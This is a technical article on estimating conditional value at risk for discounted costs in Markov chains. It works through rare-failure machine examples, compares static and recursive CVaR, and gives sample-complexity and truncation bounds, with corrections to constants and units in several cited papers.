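# Estimating the conditional value at risk of discounted cost in Markov chains, and why rare failures take many rollouts to measure

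## Discounted cost, rollouts and conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst few per cent of cases. It comes from finance, where the cases are possible losses on a portfolio and it is also called expected shortfall. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn to act by trial and error, have adopted it for settings such as robotics and medicine, where a good average is not enough if one run in a thousand ends in disaster.

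Nobody can work out the CVaR of a complex system on paper, so engineers estimate it by running the system many times, adding up each run's discounted costs, and averaging the worst totals. The number of runs needed depends on how steeply later costs are discounted, how small a share of the runs counts as the worst, and how rare failures are.

### Processes, rollouts and discounted cost

The usual model is a Markov cost process, a system that moves at random between states and incurs a cost at every step, or transition. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. An agent enters the model through its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the transition probabilities include the effect of the agent's choices, so the agent and its surroundings together form a Markov cost process. A policy that depends on the total cost so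 far also fits the model if the state includes that total. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) do much the same in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* by adding the remaining budget to the state.

A rollout is one run of the process from its starting distribution. Later costs count for less: the discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t. If cₜ is the cost at step t, the discounted cost of the rollout is

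D = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

If γ = 0.9 and a pump costs 2 on each step on which it leaks and nothing otherwise, a rollout with leaks at steps 1 and 2 has D = 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42. If the same two leaks come ten steps later, D is only 1.19. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps whose costs contribute substantially to D, which is 10 for the pump and 100 for a process with γ = 0.99. If K is the largest cost of a single step, D cannot exceed K times the horizon, or K/(1−γ), and it reaches that value only if every step costs K. The largest value D can take is the range B, which is 20 for a pump that can leak at every step.

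Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2023) set out the estimation problem in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process*. The observer doesn't know the transition probabilities or the cost function, but sees each state and cost as it occurs and can restart the process from its starting distribution at any time. The aim is an estimate that lies within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ. The number of samples this takes is the sample complexity, which Thoppe and colleagues count in transitions, though some authors count it in rollouts.

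### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

D differs from rollout to rollout, so it has a distribution. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number x for which P(D ≤ x) is at least α. At α = 0.99, at least 99% of rollouts cost no more than the VaR. The remaining share, τ = 1−α, is the tail fraction, and CVaR is the average cost over the worst τ of rollouts:

CVaR = VaR + E[(D − VaR)⁺]/(1−α)

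Here (x)⁺ stands for x when x is positive and for 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the threshold and adds the average excess over it, with the excess spread over the worst τ of rollouts only. At τ = 1 it gives the ordinary mean, and as τ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible cost. Notation varies a good deal. Wang and colleagues work with rewards, so their worst cases lie at the low end of the distribution, and Ding and Feinberg, in *CVaR Optimization for MDPs*, write α for the tail fraction itself. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the same kind of system before anyone has fixed the policy.)

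Ding and Feinberg also define CVaR by a shorter expression, the average of D given that D is at least the VaR. The two definitions agree for a continuous distribution. They can differ when many rollouts share the same cost, which is common in safety work because most rollouts contain no failure and cost 0. Suppose that one rollout in 200 costs 100 and all the others cost 0. At α = 0.99 the VaR is 0. Every rollout costs at least 0, so the short definition gives the overall mean, 0.5. Averaging only over rollouts that cost strictly more than the VaR gives 100. Both values are wrong, because half of the worst 1% of rollouts cost 100 and the other half cost 0, for an average of 50. The full formula gives the correct value, 0 + 0.5/0.01 = 50.

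Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) developed this general definition in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. They describe it as splitting an atom of probability. Of the 99.5% of rollouts that cost 0, the average includes just enough to fill the worst 1%. The same splitting applies to any finite set of outcomes. For example, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, take six equally likely losses and α = 7/12. The worst 5/12 then consists of the two largest losses in full and half of the third largest, so the average gives them weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

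Splitting also keeps CVaR steady when α changes. In the example with one disaster in 200, moving α from 0.995 to 0.9951 raises the value under the short definition from 0.5 to 100, while the true CVaR is 100 at both levels and at every higher α. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR equals the largest cost once that cost has a probability above τ. CVaR at τ = 0.01 is therefore the same whether a disaster of a given cost occurs in one rollout in 50 or one in 10.

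They also prove that CVaR is the smallest value of c + E[(D − c)⁺]/(1−α) over all thresholds c, and that the VaR is one of the thresholds that attain it. So if the expectation is exact, a slightly wrong threshold can only make the result too high.

VaR is simpler, but it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are. In the example it is 0 at α = 0.99 whether the disaster costs 100 or 100 million. CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, which means, among other things, that the CVaR of the sum of two costs never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that CVaR is coherent without assuming a continuous distribution. VaR can break this rule about sums. If two independent machines each have a 0.6% chance of costing 100, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.99, but their total cost has a VaR of 100.

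Sarykalin and colleagues point out that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, because CVaR depends on the tail of the distribution, where the data are least informative, and VaR disregards it.

### A machine that rarely breaks

Consider a machine that breaks with probability h = 0.00001 at each step. The break incurs a one-time cost C, and there are no other costs. The discount factor is γ = 0.99. Because C is incurred only once, the range B is C, far below the bound K/(1−γ) = 100C.

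The first break comes at step t with probability h(1−h)^t, and it then contributes γ^t C to the discounted cost. Summing over t gives a geometric series:

E[D] = hC × [1 + γ(1−h) + γ²(1−h)² + …] = hC/(1 − γ(1−h))

With these numbers the denominator is 0.0100099 and the mean is 0.000999C, or about 0.001C.

A second machine never breaks but needs maintenance at every step, which costs 0.00001C each time. Its discounted cost is 0.00001C/0.01 = 0.001C in every rollout. If C is a million, the first machine costs 999 on average and the second always costs 1,000. Someone who compares only the means will consider the machines nearly equivalent and slightly prefer the first, which can lose a million in one step.

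CVaR separates them. To find the worst 1% of rollouts of the breaking machine, sort them by the time of the break, since an earlier break is always dearer. The chance of a break within the first k steps is 1 − (1−h)^k, which reaches 1% at k ≈ 1,005. The worst 1% are therefore the rollouts that break within about the first thousand steps. The VaR is the discounted cost of a break just after that, 0.99^1005 × C, or about 0.00004C. Later breaks hardly matter: together they supply only about 0.004% of the mean. Nearly all the expected cost lies in the worst 1% of rollouts, so the average over those rollouts is almost exactly the mean divided by τ:

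CVaR ≈ E[D]/τ = 0.000999C/0.01 ≈ 0.1C

For the maintained machine CVaR is still 0.001C, a hundred times less.

Dividing the mean by τ is a convenient shortcut, but it has limits. When a whole number of steps k satisfies 1 − (1−h)^k = τ, the exact expression is

CVaR = (E[D]/τ) × (1 − γ^k(1−τ))

and the last factor is close to 1 only if k is much longer than the effective horizon. At τ = 0.001, k is about 100, the same as the effective horizon. The shortcut would then give about 1.0C, and the true CVaR is 0.63C.

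A machine of this kind is certain to break if it runs forever, so a useful failure probability p needs a time limit. The chance of a break within the first 100 steps is about 0.001. If that is the catastrophic event, p is a tenth of the tail fraction τ = 0.01. The machine determines p, while the analyst chooses τ. Costs within the tail are uneven. Half the rollouts in the worst 1% have a discounted cost below 0.0065C. Rollouts that break within the first 100 steps make up a tenth of the tail but contribute about 63% of its mean discounted cost, and a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains only one of them on average.

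### Risk of the total and risk at every step

In a process with many steps, "the CVaR" can mean two different numbers. Static CVaR treats the discounted cost D as a single random quantity and averages its worst values. Recursive CVaR, which other authors call nested, iterated or dynamic, applies the measure afresh at every step to the cost of that step plus the discounted risk of what follows. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives the formula for rewards; for costs, with sₜ as the state at step t, it reads

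CVaR[c₀ + γ CVaR[c₁ + γ CVaR[c₂ + … | s₂] | s₁] | s₀]

The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a small example in which static and recursive CVaR differ. A process takes two steps, each by transition A or transition B with equal probability, and incurs a cost at the end. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, and the two highest costs are 4 and 2. At τ = 0.5, the static CVaR is the average of those two costs, 3. The recursive CVaR is 4 because it counts only the worse half of the transitions at each step, which is A both times.

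The gap between recursive and static CVaR can become very large over a long horizon. Suppose a process with γ = 0.99 has a cost of 1 with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. At τ = 0.01 the CVaR of each step's cost is 1, so the recursive measure is 100, the same as if the cost were certain at every step. The actual discounted total has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, and any distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a static CVaR of at most about 8. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes a decision problem in which the same compounding leads a recursive decision-maker to accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

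Recursive CVaR can also be smaller than static CVaR. For the breaking machine at τ = 0.01, it multiplies the chance of a break at each step by 100, from h to h/τ = 0.001. Replacing h with that value in the formula for the mean gives 0.091C, a little less than the static 0.1C. The static measure is higher because it averages over rollouts that all break by about step 1,005, and a machine in that group that has lasted to step 900 is very likely to break soon.

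The case for the recursive, or nested, version concerns the choice of policies. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is still optimal given the history so far. A policy that minimises static CVaR at the outset may no longer be optimal partway through, and it may have to remember its history. Ding and Feinberg give time consistency and the ability to break the problem down state by state as the reasons for the nested form. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, object that nested values are hard to interpret because they depend in complicated ways on the order in which the rewards arrive.

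Because the policy is fixed, there are no decisions to make and time consistency doesn't matter. The severity of the worst 1% of runs depends on the distribution of D as a whole, so from here on "CVaR" means static CVaR unless qualified.

### Why random stopping cannot replace discounting

The discount factor γ is often explained as the probability of surviving each step. Under this reading, the process ends with probability 1−γ at each step, and every cost until then counts in full. This is exact for the mean, because the process is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so the cost at that step enters the expected total with weight γ^t, just as it does under discounting. *Mismatched No More* (2021) contains a short proof, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states the same identity, with the caution that in reality the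 chance of termination may depend on the state or the action.

Discounting and random stopping give the same mean cost but different tails. Suppose the cost is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99. Under discounting, D = 1/(1−0.99) = 100 in every rollout, so the VaR and the CVaR are also 100. Under random stopping, the total is the number of steps before the process ends, which has no upper limit. Its mean is also 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5, and one rollout in a hundred stops at the first step with a total of 1. At α = 0.99, its VaR is 459 and its CVaR is about 558.

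Su and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state process that loses 0.2 at every step, with γ = 0.9. They evaluate it with the entropic risk measure, which puts exponentially more weight on bad outcomes as its risk-aversion parameter rises. When the parameter is zero, discounting and random termination give the same value. As it rises, the discounted value doesn't change, because it involves no randomness, but the value under random termination steadily worsens. They conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to model random termination when the objective includes risk, and that the two values can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

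The difference between random stopping and discounting is easy to miss in the breaking machine example. Under random stopping, the total cost is C if the machine breaks before the stop, which happens with probability 0.000999, and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.01, the CVaR is therefore 0.0999C, which matches the discounted figure to three digits. They match because the two versions have equal means and nearly all the expected cost lies in the tail in both, so each CVaR is about the mean divided by τ. At τ = 0.001, the CVaR is 0.999C under random stopping but 0.63C under discounting.

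An engineer who ends simulated rollouts at random to save computing time, and adds up the costs without discounting them, will therefore get the right mean for D but generally the wrong CVaR. If the real system can shut down at random, the transition probabilities should include that chance as a move to a state the process never leaves.

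## Theory of independent samples and the effect of the tail fraction

Each rollout draws its starting state and transitions afresh, so the discounted costs of different rollouts are independent draws from one distribution. We can therefore ignore the states inside a rollout and ask how accurately we can estimate the distribution's CVaR from n independent costs D₁, …, Dₙ, each between 0 and B. Stopping a rollout after finitely many steps adds an error, but here every rollout runs long enough to make that error negligible.

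### Two formulas for the estimate

The usual estimate starts with a threshold, the estimated VaR, which is the cost at position nα, rounded up, when the n costs are sorted from smallest to largest. Thoppe and colleagues then add up all the costs at or above this threshold and divide by nτ, the expected number of rollouts in the tail. With 1,000 rollouts and τ = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest cost and the divisor is 10.

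If all the costs differ, this works well, because the sum includes at most one cost too many and the resulting error is at most the threshold divided by nτ. If there are ties, the estimate can be much too large. Suppose a rollout costs either 0 or B, and 30 of the 1,000 rollouts cost B. The 990th smallest cost is then B, the sum is 30B, and the estimate is 3B, three times the largest possible cost.

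The maintained machine from the previous section, whose cost and CVaR are both 0.001C, gives a worse result. All 1,000 costs equal the threshold, so they all enter the sum, which is C, and dividing by 10 gives an estimate of 0.1C. By coincidence, that is also the CVaR of the machine that breaks, so the formula gives the same value for both. More rollouts don't help, because the sum and the divisor grow in proportion. Dividing by the actual number of costs in the sum would fix this case, but it would bring back the short definition of CVaR, which fails when most rollouts cost 0.

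The general definition of Rockafellar and Uryasev carries over to a sample without these faults. The estimate is the smallest value, over all thresholds c, of

c + [(D₁ − c)⁺ + … + (Dₙ − c)⁺]/(nτ)

With 30 failures in 1,000 rollouts, c = 0 gives 3B and c = B gives B, so the estimate is B. The estimate can never exceed the largest observed cost, because that cost is one of the candidates for c. For the maintained machine, the estimate is exactly 0.001C. In practice, we don't need to search over thresholds, because Wang and colleagues prove an equivalent rule. For costs, this rule means averaging the nτ largest, giving the last one fractional weight if nτ is not a whole number.

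Thoppe and colleagues prove their error bounds by treating their formula as the CVaR of the observed costs. When some of those costs are tied, the formula does not equal their CVaR, and the bounds as stated fail. For the maintained machine, the error is 0.099C at every n. Bounds with the same dependence on n do hold for the Rockafellar–Uryasev form. From here on, "the estimate" means that form.

That form gives somewhat low estimates on average because it uses the threshold that gives the lowest value on the sample at hand. When costs are 0 or B and k of n rollouts fail, the estimate is B × k/(nτ), capped at B. When p = τ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the true CVaR is B. Batches with fewer than ten failures give less than B and no batch can give more, so the average estimate is below B, at about 0.88B.

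### The effective tail sample size

The average of n costs between 0 and B has a sampling error of order B/√n, while the error for CVaR is of order B/√(nτ). At the threshold v = VaR, the random part of the CVaR formula is the sample average of (D − v)⁺, divided by τ. The expected value of (D − v)⁺ is the area under the curve P(D > x) between v and B. On that interval P(D > x) is at most τ, so the observed proportion of costs above x has a standard error of at most √(τ/n). The interval is no wider than B, so the standard error of the estimated area is at most B√(τ/n), and dividing by τ gives B/√(nτ).

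Having to estimate the unknown VaR doesn't change the order of the error in the CVaR estimate. The CVaR estimate is the minimum of the sample formula over all thresholds, so it can't exceed that formula's value at the true VaR. Likewise, the true CVaR can't exceed the exact formula's value at the estimated VaR. The error in either direction is therefore at most the sampling error at a single threshold, so a bound on the sampling error that holds at all thresholds at once also bounds the error in the CVaR estimate.

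Mansouri (2026) makes this argument in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* and calls nτ the effective tail sample size. The paper is mainly about learning from confidential records, but it also shows that, without confidentiality, the best possible estimator has a worst-case average error of order B/√(nτ), or of order B if nτ is below 1. At τ = 0.01, estimating the CVaR from 10,000 rollouts is therefore about as accurate as estimating the mean from 100, and with 50 rollouts there is no useful guarantee. Changing the cost of one rollout moves the average by at most B/n, but it can move the CVaR estimate by B/(nτ), which is 0.1B for 1,000 rollouts at τ = 0.01.

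To keep the error below ε except with probability δ, the number of rollouts must be of order

n ≈ B² log(1/δ)/(τε²)

The square-root dependence on τ was known before Mansouri named it. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits it to Brown in 2007 and to Wang and Gao in 2010. Wang and colleagues point out that Brown's proof requires a continuous distribution, as Wang and Gao's appears to, and prove a bound of the same order for every bounded distribution. Safety work needs this extension because most rollouts have a cost of exactly 0, so the cost distribution is not continuous.

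Some published bounds are of order 1/(τ√n), which is larger than 1/√(τn) by a factor of 1/√τ. Thoppe and colleagues' bound on the average error has τ outside the square root, and their high-probability bound has it inside. For the same accuracy, the looser bound requires 1/τ times as many rollouts, a hundred times as many at τ = 0.01, so an engineer who plans a test from it will run far more than necessary. The extra factor comes from the method of proof. One common method puts a band of equal width, of order 1/√n, around the whole estimated distribution function, and Wang and colleagues identify it as the reason an earlier algorithm had a suboptimal dependence on τ. The estimated probabilities in the far tail have much smaller errors, of order √(τ/n), which a band of equal width does not take into account.

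### Why no estimator can do better

To prove that no estimator can reliably get within ε of the true CVaR from n rollouts, it is enough to find two distributions whose CVaRs differ by 2ε and which n rollouts can't reliably tell apart. An estimator that reliably came within ε for both distributions could be used to tell them apart.

Let a rollout cost B with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p at most τ. The worst τ of rollouts then contain all the failures, and zeros fill the rest, so

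CVaR = pB/τ

In the first distribution p = τ/2, which gives a CVaR of B/2. In the second, p is larger by 2ετ/B, which raises the CVaR by 2ε and keeps p at most τ when ε is at most B/4. The only information an estimator has is the number of failures in n rollouts. The expected number differs between the two distributions by 2nετ/B, and its standard deviation is about √(nτ/2). The difference exceeds the standard deviation only when n is at least of order B²/(τε²), which matches the number of rollouts that the estimate needs.

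With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1B, the two failure probabilities are 0.005 and 0.007, and the CVaRs are 0.5B and 0.7B. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has five failures on average under the first distribution and seven under the second. Guessing the second distribution whenever a batch has six or more failures is wrong about a third of the time. With 10,000 rollouts the averages are 50 and 70, and a threshold of 60 is still wrong for about one batch in ten.

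A rigorous version of the argument compares the two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of their means and standard deviations. The divergence measures how much evidence one rollout provides on average for one distribution against the other. Here it is at most about 8τε²/B² per rollout, and it adds up over independent rollouts. As long as the total stays below a constant, every decision rule has a substantial chance of error under at least one of the two distributions. The VaR is 0 under both, so the same limit applies even to an estimator given the exact VaR, which must still average over a tail that few rollouts reach.

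The construction with two-valued (Bernoulli) outcomes comes from Wang and colleagues, who use failure probabilities of τ and slightly less than τ. Mansouri moves the pair to τ/2. Wang and colleagues studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among A options to minimize the CVaR it loses compared with always choosing the best one. They prove that over K rounds the learner's total loss is at least of order √(AK/τ) in the worst case, compared with √(AK) when the objective is the mean.

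In both halves of the argument, each rollout is a single number. In a Markov chain, the estimator can also use the states visited, so lower bounds for that setting need separate proofs.

### Failures much rarer than the tail fraction

In the worst case above, the failure probability p is close to the tail fraction τ, but in other cases p may be thousands of times smaller than τ. The CVaR, pB/τ, is then far below B, because the average over the worst 1% of rollouts includes a few failures and many harmless runs. Once p exceeds τ, the CVaR stays at B.

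For p below τ the estimate is the number of failures times B/(nτ), so its standard error is

(B/τ) × √(p(1−p)/n)

This falls as p falls. Divided by the true value pB/τ, it becomes the relative error,

√((1−p)/(np))

which grows without limit as p falls and doesn't contain τ at all. The table gives both errors for 10,000 rollouts at τ = 0.01.

| Failure probability p | True CVaR | Expected failures | Standard error | Relative error | Rollouts needed for a 10% relative error |
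|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | B | 100 | 0.1B | 10% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01B | 1 | 0.01B | 100% | about 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001B | 0.01 | 0.001B | 1,000% | about 100 million |

In the first row, the cap at B removes the upward errors, which reduces the typical error to about 0.07B. When p is further above τ, the error is almost zero. At p = 0.02, a batch of 10,000 has about 200 failures, and the estimate falls below B only if the batch has fewer than 100. The absolute error is therefore greatest when p is near τ.

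When one rollout in a million fails, 99% of batches contain no failure and give an estimate of 0. The other 1% give at least 0.01B, a hundred times the true value. No single batch gives an estimate close to the true value, although the average over many batches approaches it.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* proves a bound that reflects the shrinking absolute error. It essentially replaces one factor of B in B/√(nτ) = √(B²/(nτ)) with the CVaR, which gives √(B·CVaR/(nτ)). When the CVaR is pB/τ, this becomes (B/τ)√(p/n), almost exactly the standard error above. The true CVaR is unknown, so the paper also shows how to rearrange the bound to use the estimated one.

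When failures are rare, a small absolute error is easy to achieve and means little. At τ = 0.01, always estimating 0, without running any rollouts, gives an error of only 0.0001B when p is one in a million. An estimate guaranteed to within 0.05B isn't accurate enough to distinguish a system that fails once in 2,000 rollouts from one that never fails. Whether this matters depends on B and on how often the system will run. If B represents a death and the system will run ten million times, reducing p from one in 10,000 to one in a million reduces the expected number of deaths from a thousand to ten.

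Choosing a smaller τ removes the dilution, but the estimate still takes many rollouts. At τ = p the CVaR is B, and the effective tail sample size drops to np, the expected number of failures. Estimating the CVaR to within 0.1B then takes about 100/p rollouts, the same number as for a 10% relative error in the last column of the table.

Real costs usually take more than two values, and the breaking machine shows what that changes. Its cost is γ^t C if it breaks at step t, so the same kind of geometric series that gave its mean also gives

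E[D²] = hC²/(1 − γ²(1−h)) ≈ 0.0005C²

and a standard deviation of about 0.022C. Its CVaR at τ = 0.01 is close to its mean divided by τ, and the estimate is likewise close to the sample mean divided by τ. With 10,000 rollouts its standard error is 0.022C, about 22% of the true value of 0.1C. The general formula B/√(nτ) gives 0.1C, more than four times too much. A relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 rollouts, as many as for a machine that costs either 0 or C and fails in one rollout in 500.

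### Batches without a failure

When no rollout fails, the estimate is 0. The standard error computed from the sample is also 0, which would suggest perfect certainty. A better approach is to ask which failure probabilities the batch makes implausible. The chance of n rollouts without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ, and this equals 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If p were any larger, a clean batch of this size would turn up less than 5% of the time. So 3/n is an upper limit on p at 95% confidence. A thousand clean rollouts give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in the batch raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

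If rollouts without a failure cost nothing, the limit on p carries over directly to CVaR:

CVaR ≤ 3B/(nτ)

For 1,000 clean rollouts at τ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.3B. With fewer than about 300, it gives more than B, so the batch provides no information about the CVaR. Showing that the CVaR is below 0.1B takes 3,000 clean rollouts.

For a fixed τ, a batch with no failures can bring the limit down to ε with a number of rollouts proportional to 1/ε, whereas an estimate with worst-case error ε needs a number proportional to 1/ε². The lower bound still holds because its two distributions have failure probabilities near τ/2, and such a system almost never produces 3,000 rollouts without a failure. An engineer can plan on the smaller number only when failures are rare, and that number is no longer enough if one occurs.

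The same reasoning covers rollouts with ordinary running costs. Let m be the largest cost in the batch. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new rollout costs more than m is at most 3/n, by the same calculation as before. In the worst case all of those rollouts cost B and all the others cost m, so

CVaR ≤ m + (B − m) × 3/(nτ)

provided that 3/n is at most τ. If m = 0.02B in the example of 1,000 rollouts, the limit is 0.31B. Almost all of it comes from costs that nobody has observed. The value of B has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the price of the machine and of whatever it might destroy, because a clean batch contains no evidence about how bad a failure would be.

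### Costs without a useful ceiling

For some costs nobody can name a sensible B. Financial losses and damage to third parties can be many times larger than anything on record, and their distributions can be so heavy-tailed that the variance is infinite. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace the ceiling with a weaker condition. They assume that the average of D^(1+λ) is at most some constant M, for a λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this bounds the variance. For smaller λ the variance may be infinite, although the mean is still finite. The error in estimating CVaR is then of order

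M^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ))/τ

At λ = 1, the error falls as 1/√n, as it does for bounded costs, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. At λ = 1/2, the error falls as 1/∛n, and halving it takes eight times as many. At λ = 0.1, halving it takes 2,048 times as many.

The tail fraction τ also matters more because it is now outside the root. At λ = 1/2, the number of rollouts grows as 1/(τε)³, so moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% multiplies it by a thousand, compared with ten for bounded costs. The two results are consistent because a ceiling B on the cost not only bounds the variance but also limits the average squared excess over the VaR to τB². This extra factor of τ moves τ inside the square root.

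Mulumudi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, using a family of distributions in which a huge loss has a probability of order 1/n. In a simplified version with two systems, one never incurs a cost and the other incurs a cost of (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n, the largest cost that the condition allows at that probability. About 37% of batches of n rollouts from the second system contain no such event and look exactly like batches from the first. Yet the two CVaRs differ by this cost times its probability, divided by τ, which equals the error rate above. With bounded costs, an event this rare could add only about B/(nτ) to the CVaR.

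The dependence on n is sound, but the paper also gives the ordinary estimate an error probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows, which can't be right. If nearly all costs are 0, a single rollout with cost nτε raises the estimate by ε. The condition on D^(1+λ) allows a batch to contain such a rollout with probability proportional to n^(−λ), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. The paper's own result on choosing between two options supports this objection. In its example, one option has the lower CVaR, but with probability n^(−λ), up to logarithmic factors, changing a single observation reverses the choice.

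The ordinary estimate therefore needs many rollouts to reach high confidence. Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse a version that caps every cost at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) before computing the CVaR. The cap makes the estimate slightly too low, by an amount of the same order as the sampling error, but the number of rollouts needed then depends only weakly on δ. Setting the cap requires values for M and λ, which describe the part of the distribution with the least data.

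The analysis extends to costs that aren't independent, such as successive records from one machine running without restarts, provided the dependence between two records decays roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. The proof divides the sequence into blocks of length about log n, separated by gaps long enough to make the blocks nearly independent, and then counts blocks instead of records. The error bound is the same as before, with n/log n in place of n. A million dependent records therefore give about the same bound as 72,000 independent ones, apart from constants that depend on how fast the dependence decays.

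The paper's argument that this loss is unavoidable is weak. It derives a limit for an estimator given only one independent draw per block, and that limit doesn't apply to an estimator that has the full sequence. Rollouts that restart from the starting distribution avoid the problem because they are independent by construction.

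## Theory of truncated rollouts and the effect of the discount factor

The discounted cost D is a sum over infinitely many steps, so every simulation must stop before the sum is complete. The results for independent samples assumed rollouts long enough for the missing part not to matter. The length needed depends on γ, and with a fixed amount of simulation time, longer rollouts mean fewer of them.

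### The estimator and its truncation error

Thoppe and colleagues analyse the simplest scheme. Given a budget of N transitions, the engineer restarts the process after every T steps, which gives m = N/T independent rollouts. (The paper rounds N/T up, which counts an unfinished last rollout. Rounding down is safer.) The truncated cost of a rollout is the sum over the steps it contains:

D_T = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(T−1) × (cost at step T−1)

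The engineer then applies the CVaR estimate to the m totals as if they were complete. A million transitions with T = 500 give 2,000 rollouts, and at τ = 0.01 the estimate is the average of the 20 largest totals. This method requires restarting the process on demand, which is usually possible with a simulator but rarely with a machine in use.

No step costs more than K, so the part of D that the cut removes is at most

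b = γ^T K + γ^(T+1) K + … = γ^T K/(1−γ)

Two properties of CVaR turn this into a bound on the error. Adding the same amount to the cost of every rollout raises the CVaR by that amount, and if one cost is at least as large as another in every rollout, its CVaR is at least as large too. When costs are never negative, D always lies between D_T and D_T + b, so

CVaR(D_T) ≤ CVaR(D) ≤ CVaR(D_T) + b

For the leaking pump, with γ = 0.9 and K = 2, truncating rollouts at step 50 lowers the CVaR by at most 0.1, while the discounted cost can be as high as 20. The bound doesn't depend on τ, so estimating the CVaR of a smaller tail doesn't require longer rollouts. Because truncation can only make the result too low, adding b/2 to the estimate halves the worst-case truncation error.

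VaR has the same two properties and therefore the same truncation bound, but its sampling error is harder to control. Thoppe and colleagues have to assume that D_T has a density that stays above some positive level around the VaR. This assumption is false for a system whose rollouts mostly have zero cost. Their CVaR bound doesn't need it.

### The high-probability bound and its constants

Combining truncation error and sampling error, Thoppe and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ. The error of the CVaR estimate is at most

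K/(1−γ) × [(1−γ^T) × √(11 log(6/δ)/(mτ)) + γ^T]

The first term in the brackets is the sampling error, which depends on the effective tail sample size mτ, and the second is the truncation error.

The theorem has the constant 11, but its proof ends with 44, in both the preprint and the published version. The proof uses an inequality by Wang and Gao that depends on the width of the interval containing the costs. Thoppe and colleagues allow any single-step cost between −K and K, an interval twice as wide as the one from 0 to K, and doubling the width multiplies the constant by four. So 44 follows from the paper's assumption, and 11 is correct for costs that are never negative, the case considered here.

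A sharper inequality makes the discrepancy less important. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) refines Wang and Gao's result, replacing 44 with 10 + 1.6ε/B for totals between −B and B. For totals between 0 and B, subtracting B/2 from each one halves the largest absolute value and reduces the constant to about 2.5.

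According to Wang and colleagues, this proof too appears to need a continuous distribution. The two properties from the truncation argument remove this requirement, because adding a tiny random amount to every total breaks all the ties and moves both the true CVaR and the Rockafellar–Uryasev estimate by no more than that amount. The bound therefore also holds for tied costs, apart from a rounding term of at most B/(mτ).

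The paper's bound on the average error has a more serious fault. It reads

32(1−γ^T)²K²/(τ(1−γ)²√m) + γ^T K/(1−γ)

The first term is a squared cost and the second is a cost, so the sum has no consistent unit. Switching from euros to cents multiplies the real error by 100 but the first term by 10,000. With large units, the bound drops below the real error. For example, suppose B is 1,000 euros, written as 0.001 million euros, and τ = 0.01. With long rollouts, the bound is about 0.0032/√m, while a system that incurs B with probability τ/2 has an average error of about 0.0056/√m.

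The mistake is already in the lemma for independent samples that the paper quotes, and it is easy to fix. Measuring cost in units of B makes the range and its square both equal to 1, and converting back gives a sampling term of 32B/(τ√m). Integrating the high-probability bound over all sizes of error gives a much better term, about 5.5B/√(mτ). At τ = 0.01, the second term requires over 3,000 times fewer rollouts.

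### How the number of transitions grows with the horizon

To reach an accuracy of ε, allow half of it for truncation and half for sampling. The truncation error is below ε/2 when

T ≥ log(2K/((1−γ)ε)) / log(1/γ)

Since log(1/γ) is close to 1−γ when γ is near 1, T is roughly the effective horizon times log(2B/ε), with B = K/(1−γ). The sampling error is below ε/2 when

m ≥ 11 log(6/δ) × K²/((1−γ)²τ(ε/2)²)

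Multiplying the two gives the number of transitions, which is of order

N ≈ K²/((1−γ)³τε²)

up to logarithms. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the length of each rollout. The other two come from the square of the range, because a longer horizon allows larger totals.

This cubic growth applies when ε is a fixed amount of cost. If ε is instead a fixed share of B, the range cancels, so the number of rollouts no longer depends on γ and the number of transitions grows only in proportion to the horizon. The table shows both cases for K = 1, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

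| γ | Range B | Rollout length, ε = 1 | Transitions, ε = 1 | Rollout length, ε = 0.1B | Transitions, ε = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 61 million | 29 | 61 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 528 | 111 billion | 299 | 630 million |
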